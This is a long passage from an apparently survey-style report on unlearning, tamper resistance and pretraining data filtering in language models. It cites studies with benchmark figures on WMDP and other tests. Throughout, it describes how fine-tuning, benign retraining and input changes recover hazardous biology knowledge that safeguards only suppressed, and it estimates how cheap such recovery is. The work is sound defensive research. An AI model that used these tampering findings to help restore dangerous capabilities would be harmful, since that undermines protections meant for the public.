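### Retraining on some facts to recover others

One way to test whether unlearning removed knowledge is to measure how quickly the model relearns the forget domain. But if the tester retrains it on the same facts that appear in the test, the model may be learning them again, and no obvious number of training steps distinguishes this from recovering knowledge it had retained.

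Deeb and Roger avoided this by choosing facts that can't be guessed from one another. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on some, and tested it on the others. The retraining data contains no information about the test facts, so any that the model recovers must have already been in its weights.

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the dates of 1,000 obscure events, and its accuracy on 200 of them falls from 70% to 30%. A tester then retrains the model on the other 800 dates, and accuracy on the 200 rises to 65%. The model has recovered 35 of the 40 percentage points it lost, or 87.5%, without being retrained on any of those 200 dates. The likely explanation is that unlearning taught the model to get such dates wrong in general, and that retraining on 800 of them reversed this for all 1,000.

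The paper's own measure is slightly different:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

If the original model in the example reached 72% after the same retraining, the recovery rate would be 65/72, or 90%. A model that had truly lost the dates would still have a recovery rate of about 35%, because it would get a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing.

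Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining. They tested an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They retrained each model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The result held for gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy in the retain domain by no more than 5%.

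Stronger unlearning with RMU didn't solve the problem. It cut accuracy to 25% in the retain domain, which covers knowledge developers would want to keep, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years. The model therefore still held the facts that unlearning was meant to remove.

The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35%, not far above guessing, after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, but it was still high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and so easier to erase, though they tried only one such dataset. Unlearning tests often use invented facts for convenience, which may make a method look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

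The birthdays also provided a control. A model that had never seen any of them was retrained on some and scored at most 31.2% on questions about the others, so the retraining taught it very little about those.

This test is better at detecting suppressed knowledge than at proving removal, because a model can pass it without having lost anything. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also works only for facts that are independent of one another, so it can't be used for skills such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

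### Results across methods

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on another 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They tried 11 ways of recovering dangerous biology knowledge, five that changed the input and six that changed the activations or weights. The table shows WMDP biology scores for four of the methods, along with a score out of ten for the model's conversation quality.

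| | Before any attack | After the best change of input | After the best change inside the model | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Simulated tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The researchers scored each method by taking the points it took off WMDP, subtracting the points it took off general ability, and dividing by the WMDP drop that would reduce the model to guessing. Before the attacks, circuit breaking had a nearly perfect score of (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96 out of 1. It also held up well against attacks that changed only the input, but retraining restored 40 of the 44 lost WMDP points.

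Of the eight methods, only simulated tampering largely withstood retraining, but it badly impaired the model's fluency. Adding latent adversarial training to RMU made little difference in this comparison. Within 16 steps, retraining undid the unlearning from every method that had preserved the model's usefulness. Some of the retraining text came from the forget domain, so this test is less strict than Deeb and Roger's, but a model can't learn much biology in 16 steps.

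Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied why harmless training data can bring forgotten facts back. Earlier work had suggested that the data needs to be on a related topic. They found that the advantage of related data mostly disappeared when every dataset got the same amount of training, and that similar sentence structure mattered more. In their main experiment, a model unlearned ten invented authors. It recovered their names more readily after training on similar questions about other authors than after training on different facts about the same ten.

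This suggests that unlearning had partly taught the model to fail at one form of question. Yoon and colleagues rewrote the forget questions in many forms before unlearning, which reduced the recovery and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Their main evidence also comes from invented facts learned by fine-tuning, so the method may not work as well on knowledge from pretraining.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

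Lee and colleagues' imitation experiment suggests a way to remove knowledge more thoroughly. The student that started from random weights matched the oracle and did not relearn quickly. A developer has no oracle to copy, but could apply unlearning to an existing model and then distill it, which means training a new model from random weights to imitate its outputs. Because the new model is trained only on those outputs and does not inherit the old weights, knowledge that the old model no longer shows is unlikely to transfer.

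Lee and colleagues applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, and distilled the unlearned models into students. They then trained the students on the forget domain for up to 500 steps at several learning rates and kept the result in which the student relearned the most. The students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the forget domain.

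A distilled model can only be as good as its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8% on those it was meant to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for another method, and distillation helped the RMU model less.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They set the student's starting weights to

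θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where *N* is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0, which leaves the unlearned model as it is, to 1, which replaces its weights entirely. They then distilled the undamaged teacher into this student. A higher α gave more resistance to relearning and took more computing to repair. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the forget domain, for 60–80% of the computing, and the researchers had to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

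Those results come from small models trained for the purpose. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights on the WMDP benchmark, and tested it against seven kinds of retraining. The model relearned more slowly than with unlearning alone but lost 4.88% on a general knowledge test, and other methods achieved a similar balance. They attribute the loss to the short repair phase, which used data equal to 0.015% of the original pretraining text. A large developer could use far more data, but this experiment does not show how much of the loss that would remove.

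### Sealing the pathways for relearning

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make the knowledge harder to learn in the first place. Training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change to the weight would affect the loss. If the gradient is close to zero, training hardly changes the weight.

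Many models contain gates that pass a signal on or hold it back. In the models this paper studied, the gate function is

φ(u) = u / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

and the gradient of a weight feeding the gate includes the slope of this function as a factor. At *u* = 0 the slope is 0.5. At *u* = −10 it is about −0.0004, so the update through that gate would be more than a thousand times smaller, other things being equal.

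The method briefly trains a throwaway copy of the model on text from the forget domain and records which gates open further. It then trains the original model to keep those gates at strongly negative values when processing such text. Other terms in the training objective suppress answers in the forget domain and preserve ordinary abilities.

Li and colleagues tested the sealed model by fine-tuning it on forget-domain documents that the defender had not used. After 125 steps, it scored 34.1% on WMDP biology, compared with 34.8% for RMU, an older method, and 65.4% for an undefended model. In cybersecurity, the sealed model scored 30.2% and the best older method scored 31.1%. The improvement over older methods was less than one percentage point in each subject, and RMU did slightly better on the paper's two other biology measures.

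The researchers also tested whether sealing could stop six models from learning new facts about invented authors. Sealing ranked first or second among the defences on 34 of 36 measurements, but a high rank did not always mean that it worked. On a 9-billion-weight Qwen model, every defence failed on one measure of how well the model could reproduce the new facts when the attacker's facts differed from the defender's. The model scored 92.9% on that measure with sealing and 90.9% with no defence.

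RMU did well in these tests, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Che and colleagues, where its score rose to 57%. The two groups used different models and retrained them differently. A low score after one kind of retraining is weak evidence of what another kind would recover, so a fair test has to try several.

### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

If dangerous and ordinary knowledge share the same weights, a developer could try to separate them and delete the dangerous part. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) do this with mixture-of-experts models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

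The method adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the ones the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones. The router learns to send each kind of text to the matching experts. The developer then removes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

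The table gives WMDP biology scores for three open-weight models. The last two rows show the effect of ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instruction data with the life-science parts removed.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After cutting out the new experts | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| After the RMU cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
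| Cut and cleaned model after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Same cleanup without the new experts, after fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Cutting out the experts did remove knowledge. When the researchers cut the same number of old experts from Intern-S2 at random, its score stayed at about 79%. But the retained parameters still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points of the benchmark score until the cleanup, which lowered the score more than the cutting did.

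Fine-tuning on data unrelated to biology then raised the scores again. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 returned almost exactly to their scores from before the RMU cleanup, while Gemma 4 regained less. The recovery in the first two models is what we would expect if cutting removed some of the knowledge and RMU only hid the rest, though the close match may be partly chance. All three models ended about 16 points below versions that had only the cleanup, so the new experts made a lasting difference.

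Jin and colleagues emphasise a lower figure for Qwen3.5, 42.8%. They put the experts back, fine-tuned the complete model and then removed the experts again, intending new hazardous knowledge to collect in the part they would delete. This method helps a company that wants to finish training a model before publishing it. Someone who downloads the published model doesn't have the extra experts, so the higher scores in the table are a better guide to what their fine-tuning could restore. The study tested ordinary fine-tuning, and deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge might restore more.

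Separation also makes models lose some legitimate knowledge. Qwen3.5's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, and across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the decline.

The same study shows why developers should not choose a method by its score straight after unlearning. On Gemma 4, RMU and gradient difference initially scored about 29%, below the new method's 33.6%, but the same fine-tuning raised their scores to 60.8% and 77.4%. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal.

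### Whether removal is too strict a standard

Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removing the knowledge. It may be enough to make it so hard to reach that the people who would misuse it give up or look elsewhere. By that standard, a method that fails a relearning test could still be worth using.

There is a good case that suppressing knowledge, even without removing it, can be a real obstacle to users of hosted models who can change only the input. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, the most effective input change raised the circuit-broken model's score by only two points.

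It is hard to know how well unlearning has suppressed knowledge. RMU withstood many automated searches for inputs that would recover the knowledge before people writing their own inputs got past it. Relearning tests can help. On 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues studied, retraining recovered at least as much as the best change of input did, and on 60 of the 65 it matched or beat a private method from the UK AI Security Institute. If retraining recovers little, the developer therefore has some evidence that untried inputs would also recover little. If it recovers a lot, the model may still be safe on a server, but the developer needs other evidence to show that.

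The objection is currently much weaker for models with published weights. It would hold only if recovering the knowledge took a lot of work, but a few training steps were enough to undo most of these methods. Only one person has to do that work, because they can then share the altered model with everyone else.

Gradient sealing sets a higher standard than removal, because it is meant to make the knowledge harder to learn than it would be for a model that never had it. Judging a method by either standard requires comparing the treated model with a similar one that never learned the subject. Lee and colleagues included such a model in their small-scale experiments. Jin and colleagues did not, so their results don't show how far the cut and cleaned models are from one that never learned the biology.

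## Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

Refusal training and unlearning both start with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. In data filtering, developers remove text on a chosen subject from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. The first premise of the argument against relying on refusals is that pretraining gives the model the capability. If filtering prevents this, there is no latent capability for an unusual input or a small adjustment to bring out.

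Filtering also changes what a relearning test measures. A perfect filter would produce a model that never learned the subject, which researchers need as a comparison when they judge unlearning. A relearning test on that model would measure how much training it takes to learn the subject for the first time. Real filters let some text through, so filtered models fall somewhat short of this ideal.

### A word list, then a classifier

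In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to filter out the kind of biology that the WMDP benchmark covers, which is close to the knowledge needed for a biological weapon. Pretraining data can run to billions of documents, so running even a small classifier on all of them takes a lot of compute. They used a keyword search, which takes little compute, to choose which documents to run a classifier on.

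The researchers had a language model extract specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, then dropped those that were also common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178. Any document containing two or more of these terms went to the classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. This helped the classifier recognise the subject in other kinds of writing. Preparing and running the full pipeline took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

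Two numbers describe how well a filter works:

recall = unwanted documents deleted / all unwanted documents

precision = unwanted documents deleted / all documents deleted

In a test on papers and web pages, the word list alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. For every 100 unwanted documents, it would catch 98, miss two and delete about 125 harmless ones. (Many of the harmless web pages in the test were ones the list had already flagged, so its precision on a whole corpus could be different.)

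The classifier lets a developer keep some of the harmless documents that the word list flags, at the risk of missing more unwanted ones. In the last phase of pretraining, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents. When a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and rejected only those with more than about a 1% chance of being unwanted, the share fell to 4.96%. Raising the threshold to 50% reduced it to 2.02%.

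O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The final 50 billion contained more instructions and specialist text than the rest. For the first 500 billion tokens, both filtered models in the table had the same word-list filter, which removed 8.42% of documents. They differed only in the final phase. Guessing on the biology questions would score about 25%.

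| Filter in the final phase | Biology, answers shown together | Biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter in either phase | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They did better when they saw all four answers, perhaps because they could use clues in the wording. On the full WMDP biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers had excluded questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, but some clues may have remained.

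General ability changed little. Almost all of the apparent improvement in the last row came from one reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering makes a model better. The model filtered by the word list alone lost 1.7 percentage points on a broad knowledge test, a drop only partly reflected in its average.

### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained their models on scientific papers about the filtered subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. In the earlier work the researchers reviewed, a few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo existing safeguards applied after pretraining.

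The contrast was clearest when the researchers retrained the models on harmless Wikipedia text, as a company might fine-tune a model on its own documents. The unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, which disrupts activations on chosen material, quickly regained its performance on the biology questions, but the filtered models' scores did not rise. The Wikipedia text contained little of the knowledge needed to answer the questions, so the unfiltered model must have been recovering knowledge it had kept, while the filtered models had little to recover.

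The distinction between eliciting and teaching predicts this result. The result also means that filtering, unlike circuit breaking, protects against restoring a capability by accident. Someone with no interest in biology could restore a suppressed capability just by adapting a circuit-broken model to their own work.

Combining the methods protected against some attacks better than either alone. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a more ambitious combination, which failed. They added documents containing false biology to the filtered models' final training phase, hoping to make the real subject harder to learn. The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that exposure to so much biological vocabulary helped the models guess.

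These models had modest capabilities even for their size. The researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered version passed 50% on the public WMDP biology test, and did not turn them into chat assistants. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need from a model to carry out a dangerous project.

Anthropic has tried filtering out a broader range of weapons knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to chance, while useful capabilities stayed about the same. On a four-choice test, for example, a fall of this size would take a model from 55% to 45%. The model would lose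 a third of its 30-point lead over guessing but still know a good deal about these weapons.

### Filtering single tokens

Documents often mix subjects. An article about a greenhouse, for example, may include one sentence on foodborne illness. Keeping the article teaches the model a little medicine, but deleting it also removes the text about growing vegetables. Rathi and Radford avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

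To train a token-level filter for medical text, the researchers needed to know which tokens were medical, but existing datasets label whole documents at best. They made their own labels using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features, and selected 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. In a phrase such as "insert the catheter", this catches all three words. They then used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.

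The filter can treat a medical token in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the token but doesn't train the model to predict it, while removal replaces the token with a placeholder so the model never sees it. Rathi and Radford tested both methods, along with document filtering, on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they varied filter strictness for a 521-million-parameter model, token filtering reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

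They measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

Here *C* is the computing used to train the filtered model, *L* is its loss on medical text, and C₀(L) is the computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. Suppose unfiltered models give these results:

| Training compute (units) | Loss on medical text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 3.24 |
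| 1,000 | 2.92 |
| 10,000 | 2.62 |

A filtered model trained with 10,000 units of compute has a medical loss of 3.24. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with 100 units, so the slowdown is 100-fold. If the filtered model's loss were 3.60, the slowdown would be 1,000-fold. Moderate differences in loss correspond to very large slowdowns because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 10% in this example.

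For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, token removal slowed medical learning more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. Models trained with token filtering gave correct written answers to common health questions no more than a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and document filtering caused a smaller drop. Scores outside medicine and biology did not noticeably fall.

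In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and suggest an explanation. Much of what a small model learns from any text is general, such as grammar and common vocabulary, and a filtered model can learn this from text on other subjects. As models grow, more of their improvement on a subject comes from knowledge specific to it, so a filtered model, which never sees that knowledge, falls further behind.

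The 7,000-fold figure describes how far behind the filtered model is when pretraining ends. Catching up need not take 7,000 times as long, because a person can retrain the model on purely medical text, whereas general web text is mostly about other things. In Rathi and Radford's retraining tests at the largest size, a model filtered by token removal took 13 times as many tokens to recover as one treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. A model filtered by document took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different models, subjects and retraining, so a single multiple for the strength of filtering would be misleading.

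When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively, which still removes a larger share of medical text than of other text. A large enough model can learn other subjects from the remaining text, but it does somewhat worse at all of them.

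### Whether an ignorant model can learn to refuse

A developer who filters out a subject will usually still want the model to decline questions about it, because a filtered model may otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. One of Rathi and Radford's models, asked about dry lips, gave cancer and heart disease as possible causes. A model might seem to need to know what a dangerous question is about before it can learn to refuse it.

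O'Brien and colleagues describe two studies that support this worry. In both, developers removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data and then gave the models safety training. Some types of input got past these models' safeguards more easily than they got past those of unfiltered models.

Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from pretraining data made it easier to teach a model to refuse health questions. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The loss-masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtering model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health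 questions, so it had not learned to tell them apart.

Their explanation is that the model trained with tokens removed can solve the task by detecting unfamiliar words, such as medical terms it never trained on. This doesn't work for toxic text, which mostly consists of words that also occur in harmless text.

However, the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, because both subjects were unfamiliar to them. Developers could probably train such a model to refuse a whole subject that was filtered out, but training it to refuse one part of that subject and discuss another would be harder. The test used ordinary health questions and did not include inputs designed to get past the refusals.

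O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the studies. Knowledge of a science consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so deleting those documents can keep it out of a model. Toxicity, however, is a tendency in how a model behaves, and a model can be rude or try to help with a crime without specialist knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

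### Confining a subject to removable weights

All these filters depend on labels, and the model learns as usual from any text they miss. Gradient routing instead keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it, and the developer deletes those weights afterwards. Jin and colleagues did something similar with removable experts, but they started from finished models whose ordinary weights already held the knowledge. Gradient routing is used from the start of pretraining, before the knowledge has spread.

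Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer they reserved a small group of weights for it. Training then depended on the label of the text:

- For text labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but training updates only the reserved weights.
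- For a sample of text labelled as something else, the software switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- For all remaining text, training proceeds normally and can update any weight.

In simplified form, one training step on biology text is

θ_reserved ← θ_reserved − η ∇L

θ_other ← θ_other

where *η* sets the size of the step and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

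Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters, a narrow one that deleted only biology articles and a broad one that also deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how many biology tokens each model had to be retrained on to match an unfiltered model's loss on biology. It also shows the training penalty, which is the share of the unfiltered model's training compute that could be cut before its loss rose to that of the masked or filtered model.

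| | Biology tokens needed to recover | Penalty on related sciences | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 38% | 5–6% |
| Broad filter | 92 million | 67% | −15% |
| Narrow filter | 85 million | 7% | −10% |
| RMU | 13 million | not given | not given |

The filters had negative penalties on general knowledge because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps and so saw more general text. The paper gives masking's penalty there as 5% in one place and 6% in another. On biology, masking had a penalty of 99%, a 100-fold slowdown, and the filters had penalties of 95–96%, a 20- to 25-fold slowdown.

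Masking seems to have removed the biology, judged against a model that never learned the subject, while RMU had mostly hidden it. The masked model saw every biology article during training, yet needed as much retraining as a model that had seen none of them. It had a slightly higher loss on general text, which might have slowed its relearning. To check, the researchers retrained filtered models from earlier checkpoints that were about as weak on general text as the masked model. The masked model still took about as long as the one with the narrow filter. However, its biology loss fell faster at the start, so some of the knowledge may have been easier to recover.

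Masking has its clearest advantage over filtering when labels are missing. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine the Spanish to reserved weights. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Filtering would have missed the unlabelled text, so the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

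This works because the labelled Spanish text trains the reserved weights to handle Spanish. When the model encounters unlabelled Spanish, those weights already process much of it, so training mostly changes them. The effect became stronger as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although even the largest is tiny by current standards.

Roland and colleagues tested the approach on larger models. They gave each sensitive subject, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, its own removable module. With complete labels, deleting a module gave results close to data filtering at every size up to 5 billion parameters. One training run also produced five versions of the model with different subjects available, while filtering would have required five runs.

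Roland and colleagues then left half of the training data unlabelled. With filtering, the 800-million-parameter model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. Removable modules lowered this to 60%, but the model had still learned much of what an ordinary model learns about those subjects. The retraining test used only about half a million tokens, and they expect that more would partly restore the model's knowledge of the subjects, as it would in a filtered model. They also don't know whether later training, such as refusal training, would weaken the separation.

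### What a filter cannot single out

Filters and removable modules both require someone to define the unwanted subject, which is easiest when the subject has its own vocabulary and literature. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives computer security as a harder case, because attacking and defending a system require much of the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues accept that when a harmful capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly.

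A model might also acquire a dangerous capability from text that any reasonable filter would let through. Language models can combine facts from different training documents to draw conclusions that no single document contains. Some text could also teach a capability without mentioning its subject. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier detects tokens about medicine, which may not be exactly the tokens that make a model better at medicine.

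In the published experiments, filtering has been more effective on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a sufficiently capable model can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest in Roland and colleagues' experiments has 5 billion, so neither study rules out a reversal in the leading models.

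### Harder to undo and still cheap to undo

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied filtering in models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as other language models learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict how a change to a protein will affect it. Developers usually release them with open weights, and a few of the models could help someone do harm, so some developers already filter the training data.

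The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without data on a class of proteins that could be misused. Filtering out this data made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins, and the effect grew with model size. At predicting the effects of changes to proteins in the removed class, filtered models improved with size about 36% as much as unfiltered models did, compared with about 99% for other proteins. When the researchers removed only part of the class, performance on the rest of it was mostly unaffected. The models had apparently learned about each group of proteins from its own data and could not easily work it out from the others. This gives some reassurance that models will not easily infer removed knowledge from approved data.

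However, retraining on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance. Retraining even the largest model cost about 80 dollars in computing. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model of each kind, all from a single model family, so the exact trend is uncertain.

They also estimate that a retraining run on the scale of the one in *Deep Ignorance* would now cost less than 100 dollars in computing, provided the person already had suitable data. That run used 300 million tokens, many more than earlier attacks but only about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues write of their own result that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount".

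These results are compatible because one compares safeguards with each other and the other compares a safeguard with what a person can afford. If undoing an unlearning method costs 2 dollars and undoing a filter costs 80, the filter is 40 times as expensive to undo, but a hobbyist can afford either. If both costs were 1,000 times higher, at 2,000 and 80,000 dollars, the ratio would be the same, but the filter would stop many people who could afford to undo the unlearning method.

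In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They took one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They call this suppression, but it is meant to do more than hide existing knowledge, since the model has learned little medicine.

The table shows how many tokens of medical papers each model needed in retraining to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

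| | 113 million parameters | About 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the larger size, suppression made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone, while reducing its general performance only slightly. Suppression therefore did more than remove medical knowledge, since it left the model less able to learn medicine than a model whose training had left the subject out. Even so, 2.09 million tokens of retraining data is 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi describe the amounts as small in absolute terms. On medical exam questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of their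 longer retraining runs.

The token counts for filtering without suppression are hundreds of times lower than those in Shilov and colleagues' study, where a filtered model needed 85 to 92 million tokens. The main reason is probably that the studies set different targets. Shilov and colleagues asked when the model would match one that had trained on about 137 million tokens of biology from the same encyclopedia. Glarou and Jaggi's target was the loss on scientific papers of an unfiltered model trained on web pages. A little retraining on papers teaches a model how papers are written, which lowers the loss before the model has learned much medicine. The number of tokens needed for recovery therefore depends heavily on the test that defines recovery.

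Restoring knowledge to a filtered model also takes more than computing power. Someone undoing an unlearning method may need no dangerous material, because ordinary text or a fraction of the forgotten facts can bring back the rest. But a filtered model lacks the knowledge, so the person must find or write good training data on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues consider this the more serious obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which avoid truly dangerous information, cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. They also say that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such data relates to its effect on a model.

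How effective this obstacle is depends on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of data out of their estimate because most of the relevant protein data is public. For knowledge that is secret or rarely written down, data could cost far more than computing. Even so, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance* writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

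The case for filtering pretraining data is stronger when a company keeps the weights private and does not sell fine-tuning, because customers can then try to extract the knowledge only through their inputs. If the filter worked, the weights contain little of that knowledge to extract, although a customer can still supply missing information in the prompt.

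## What a model can still do without the knowledge

Knowledge, skill and in-context learning are different abilities, and a language model can lose one of them and keep the others. Knowledge is the facts stored in the model's weights. A skill is the ability to carry out a kind of task, such as finding the error in a program. In-context learning is the ability to use facts that appear only in the prompt. Similarly, someone who has never heard of a dish can still cook it from a recipe, and an experienced cook will do it better than a beginner.

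Data filtering and unlearning target stored facts, and most tests of these methods measure factual knowledge. Neither method could sensibly remove in-context learning as a whole, because a model needs it to summarise a report or follow almost any instruction. It is less clear whether they could remove harmful skills, since a model may learn most of such a skill from harmless practice.

### The open-book test

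O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use biology they had never learned. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the filtered subject. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models then took the test closed-book, with only the questions, and open-book, with the abstract in the prompt.

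The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering had kept them from learning the facts, but they could still understand those facts in a prompt because a model can learn to read from text on any subject. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even when the prompt contained the answer. This is probably because circuit breaking disrupts activations according to what the text is about, so it matters little whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. Circuit breaking therefore covers a weakness of filtering, but no defence in the study held against every combination of attacks.

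O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can connect a model to a search tool could also search without the model, so the model probably adds little. The design of their test supports this, because they asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract. A model that passes has therefore done only what its user could also do.

The reply is weaker when finding and reading a passage is not enough. A person may not know which of a thousand papers matters, may not understand the right one, or may have to combine results from several. In the open-book test, the model always received the right abstract and had to answer one question about it, so the results can't show how much a filtered model would help with these problems.

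Developers can also use in-context learning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive information in a separate database and give its filtered model access only when serving trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, while other customers would use the model without the database. The company would have to host the model itself, and this would protect only information that is hard to find elsewhere, since customers can paste anything they find into the prompt.

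### Rebuilding missing knowledge

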